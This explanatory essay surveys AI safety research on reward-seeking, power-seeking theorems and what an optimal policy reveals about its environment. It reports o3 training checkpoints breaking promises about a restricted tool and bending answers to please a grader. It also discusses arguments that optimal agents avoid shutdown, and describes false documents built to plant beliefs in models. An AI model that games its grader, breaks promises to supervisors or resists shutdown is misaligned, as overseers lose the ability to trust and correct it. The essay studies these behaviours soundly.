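A single action is rarely enough to identify the motive behind it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could test whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. The paper recommends similar tests for language models, in which researchers change a model's beliefs and see whether its actions change.

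Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, carried out such a test. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Their method works as follows:

1. Write realistic but false documents, such as news articles and textbooks, stating that the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
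2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, without stating the preferences in the prompt.
4. Subtract one copy's rate of the behaviour from the other's.

For a behaviour $f$, such as writing a particular kind of loop in computer code, the result is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{other authority prefers } f).$$

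Both copies read about both behaviours, so a gap is unlikely to arise just because the documents mentioned one behaviour. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt, or recognise it as a test.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an older OpenAI model, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, and then cannot finish its work without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

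| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues also measured preferences about coding style in 14 evaluations. On average, the grader gap rose during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. The size of the trend varied between evaluations.

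To validate the method on models with known dispositions, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, adds a test on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. After that training, the average gap for gpt-oss-120b on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less for a second model, which had picked up cheating less strongly.

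This is better evidence of pursuit than a high score or a single case of cheating, because the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader, and its behaviour changed as a result. It counts against any claim that reinforcement learning leaves language models indifferent to their graders. But the checkpoints came from one run and had no safety training, so the figures do not apply directly to models the public uses.

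The results also do not fully settle the dispute with Turner. A model that breaks its promise both finishes the task and satisfies the grader, so it never has to choose between the two. One example comes closer to his test. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers say they hand-picked their example transcripts, so this one does not show how often such choices occur.

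Even a large grader gap does not show why a model follows the grader. The model may value high scores for their own sake, or it may want to avoid further changes to its parameters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might want its individual actions reinforced, or want its developers to deploy it regardless of its reward. Any of these motives could lead a model to break the promise, but they predict different behaviour once the model believes that no grader is present or that its deployment is secure.

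### From optimality to power-seeking

Some people infer that a system that is optimal for a reward is likely to seek power, for example by resisting being switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a mathematical basis for this inference. It defines power in a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. An agent with more outcomes open to it usually has more power in this sense.

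The argument rests on counting the reward assignments that make each choice optimal. A robot boat drifts down a river that is too fast for it to turn back. The left channel leads to one mooring, and the right channel leads to a basin from which the boat can reach any of three others. Wherever it moors, it stays for good. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four moorings in 24 ways, with no reward for the basin. If later rewards count almost as much as early ones, going left is optimal only in the 6 cases where the left mooring has the 4, and going right is optimal in the other 18.

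The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, one of which contains a copy of the other. If you rearrange any reward function's values among the states in every possible way, at least as many rearrangements make it strictly better to head for the larger set as for the smaller one. For an agent that can be switched off, being off is like the smaller set, because it is one outcome compared with many.

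Several assumptions do the work:

- The reward depends on the states the agent reaches.
- The theorem counts all rearrangements of the reward equally.
- The agent acts optimally for its reward in a known environment.
- For conclusions about final outcomes, the agent has to be patient. The right-hand moorings are one step further away. With a discount factor of 0.7, going left is also optimal when the left mooring has the 3, because a 4 one step later is worth only 2.8. Each channel is then best in 12 of the 24 cases.

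In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Turner connects the result to systems that consider a range of outcomes and pick the one a rule ranks highest. A fitted reward does not have to work like that. Suppose the boat can turn its rudder to port, straight ahead or to starboard after entering either channel. The rudder determines where the boat moors in the right channel but makes no difference in the left, which has only one mooring. If the criterion can score rudder movements as well as moorings, there are six possible runs, three in each channel. Exactly half of the possible rankings of these runs put a left-channel run first, so the boat no longer tends to keep its options open, even though the river has not changed.

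The fitted reward also fails for a simpler reason. Suppose an observer sees the boat go left and constructs a reward of 1 for every movement it made. The theorem's "at least as many" refers to rewards counted without regard to what the agent does, so it does not apply to a reward chosen because of what the boat did. Predicting that a system will seek power requires evidence that it pursues outcomes and some reason to think that its goals resemble the theorem's collection of rewards. The dispute about coherence arguments concerned a similar missing premise.

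Even when a designer states a reward beforehand, the theorem does not imply that this particular reward favours power. Designers do not choose rewards at random. A designer who wants the boat at the left mooring will put the highest reward there, and the optimal policy will be to go left.

Krakovna and Kramár (2023) adapted the theorem to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of them. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutting down. Training has not determined how these goals rank the new outcomes, so the counting argument applies to those rankings. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

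This version answers the complaint that nobody trains systems on random rewards. It still assumes that training produces a goal, which Turner's later argument about reward and the reflex explanation of CoinRun both put in doubt. It also assumes that the learned goal is something like a random draw from the compatible ones. CoinRun casts doubt on this too, because Langosco and colleagues' agents behaved the same way when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. This suggests that the learning algorithm strongly favours some compatible goals over others, which could make power-seeking more or less likely than counting compatible goals would indicate.

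### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

When an observer already knows the reward, calling a policy optimal can be very informative. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer learns about an unfamiliar environment from being told which policy is optimal there. If the environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions in each state, the answer is exactly

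$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}.$$

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. With 10 states and 4 actions, the observer learns 20 bits.

Suppose a robot moves between a warm room and a cold room, and its reward is higher in the warm room. In each room it can pull lever A or lever B, and each lever has its own unknown chance of sending it to the warm room next. In each room, the optimal policy is to pull the lever more likely to lead to the warm room. An observer who learns that the optimal policy pulls A in both rooms therefore learns that A is the better lever for reaching the warm room from each. Each of these two facts had an even chance of being false, so the observer gains 2 bits, which matches the formula's result, $2 \log_2 2 = 2$.

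The general proof has the same structure:

1. With $m$ actions in each of $n$ states, there are $m^n$ policies that always take the same action in the same state.
2. Take two of these policies. In every state where they differ, swap the effects of the two actions they take. The second policy now does in the altered environment exactly what the first did in the original.
3. So if the first policy is optimal in the original environment, the second is optimal in the altered one. Swapping pairs up equally probable environments, and each policy is therefore optimal in the same share of them.
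4. Ties between policies have zero probability. Learning the optimal policy thus narrows the possible environments to one part in $m^n$, which is worth $\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m$ bits.

The result holds whether reward is discounted, averaged or summed over a finite number of steps, with a small exception for some one-step tasks. It requires the reward to depend only on the state and to differ between at least two states. The robot has to see which state it is in, and its policy cannot use memory or randomness. Before learning the policy, the observer treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. Harwood and colleagues show that other starting beliefs also work if they favour no action over another.

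This is consistent with the proof that every policy is optimal for some reward. Harwood and colleagues fix the reward and vary the environment, whereas the 1-or-0 construction fixes the environment and varies the reward, which it also allows to depend on the action. The two rooms show how the information decreases as the observer knows less about the reward. Lever A may be better for warmth in both rooms, in neither, in only the first, or in only the second, and these four kinds of environment are equally likely.

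| What the observer knows about the reward | Kinds of environment left after learning that A is optimal in both rooms | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| It is higher in the warm room | 1 of 4 | 2 bits |
| It is higher in one of the rooms, but not which | 2 of 4 | 1 bit |
| It may depend on the lever as well as the room | 4 of 4 | 0 bits |

In the middle row, lever A is either better for warmth in both rooms or better for cold in both. In the last row, a reward for pulling A makes the policy optimal regardless of what the levers do.

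Harwood and colleagues describe the information as an implicit world model, but they make no claim about what is inside the system. A robot that follows a card reading "A in the warm room, A in the cold room" carries the same 2 bits as one that has studied the levers. The information is also only a small part of what there is to know. The policy shows which of two probabilities is larger in each room, but not the value of any of the four.

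The hardest condition for a trained system to meet is exact optimality for a reward the observer knows. Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies for later work. An observer who is wrong about the reward can also be confidently wrong about the environment. If the robot pulls A in both rooms, an observer who assumes it is rewarded for warmth will conclude that A is the better lever for warmth. But if the robot is in fact optimal for staying cold, A is the worse lever for warmth.
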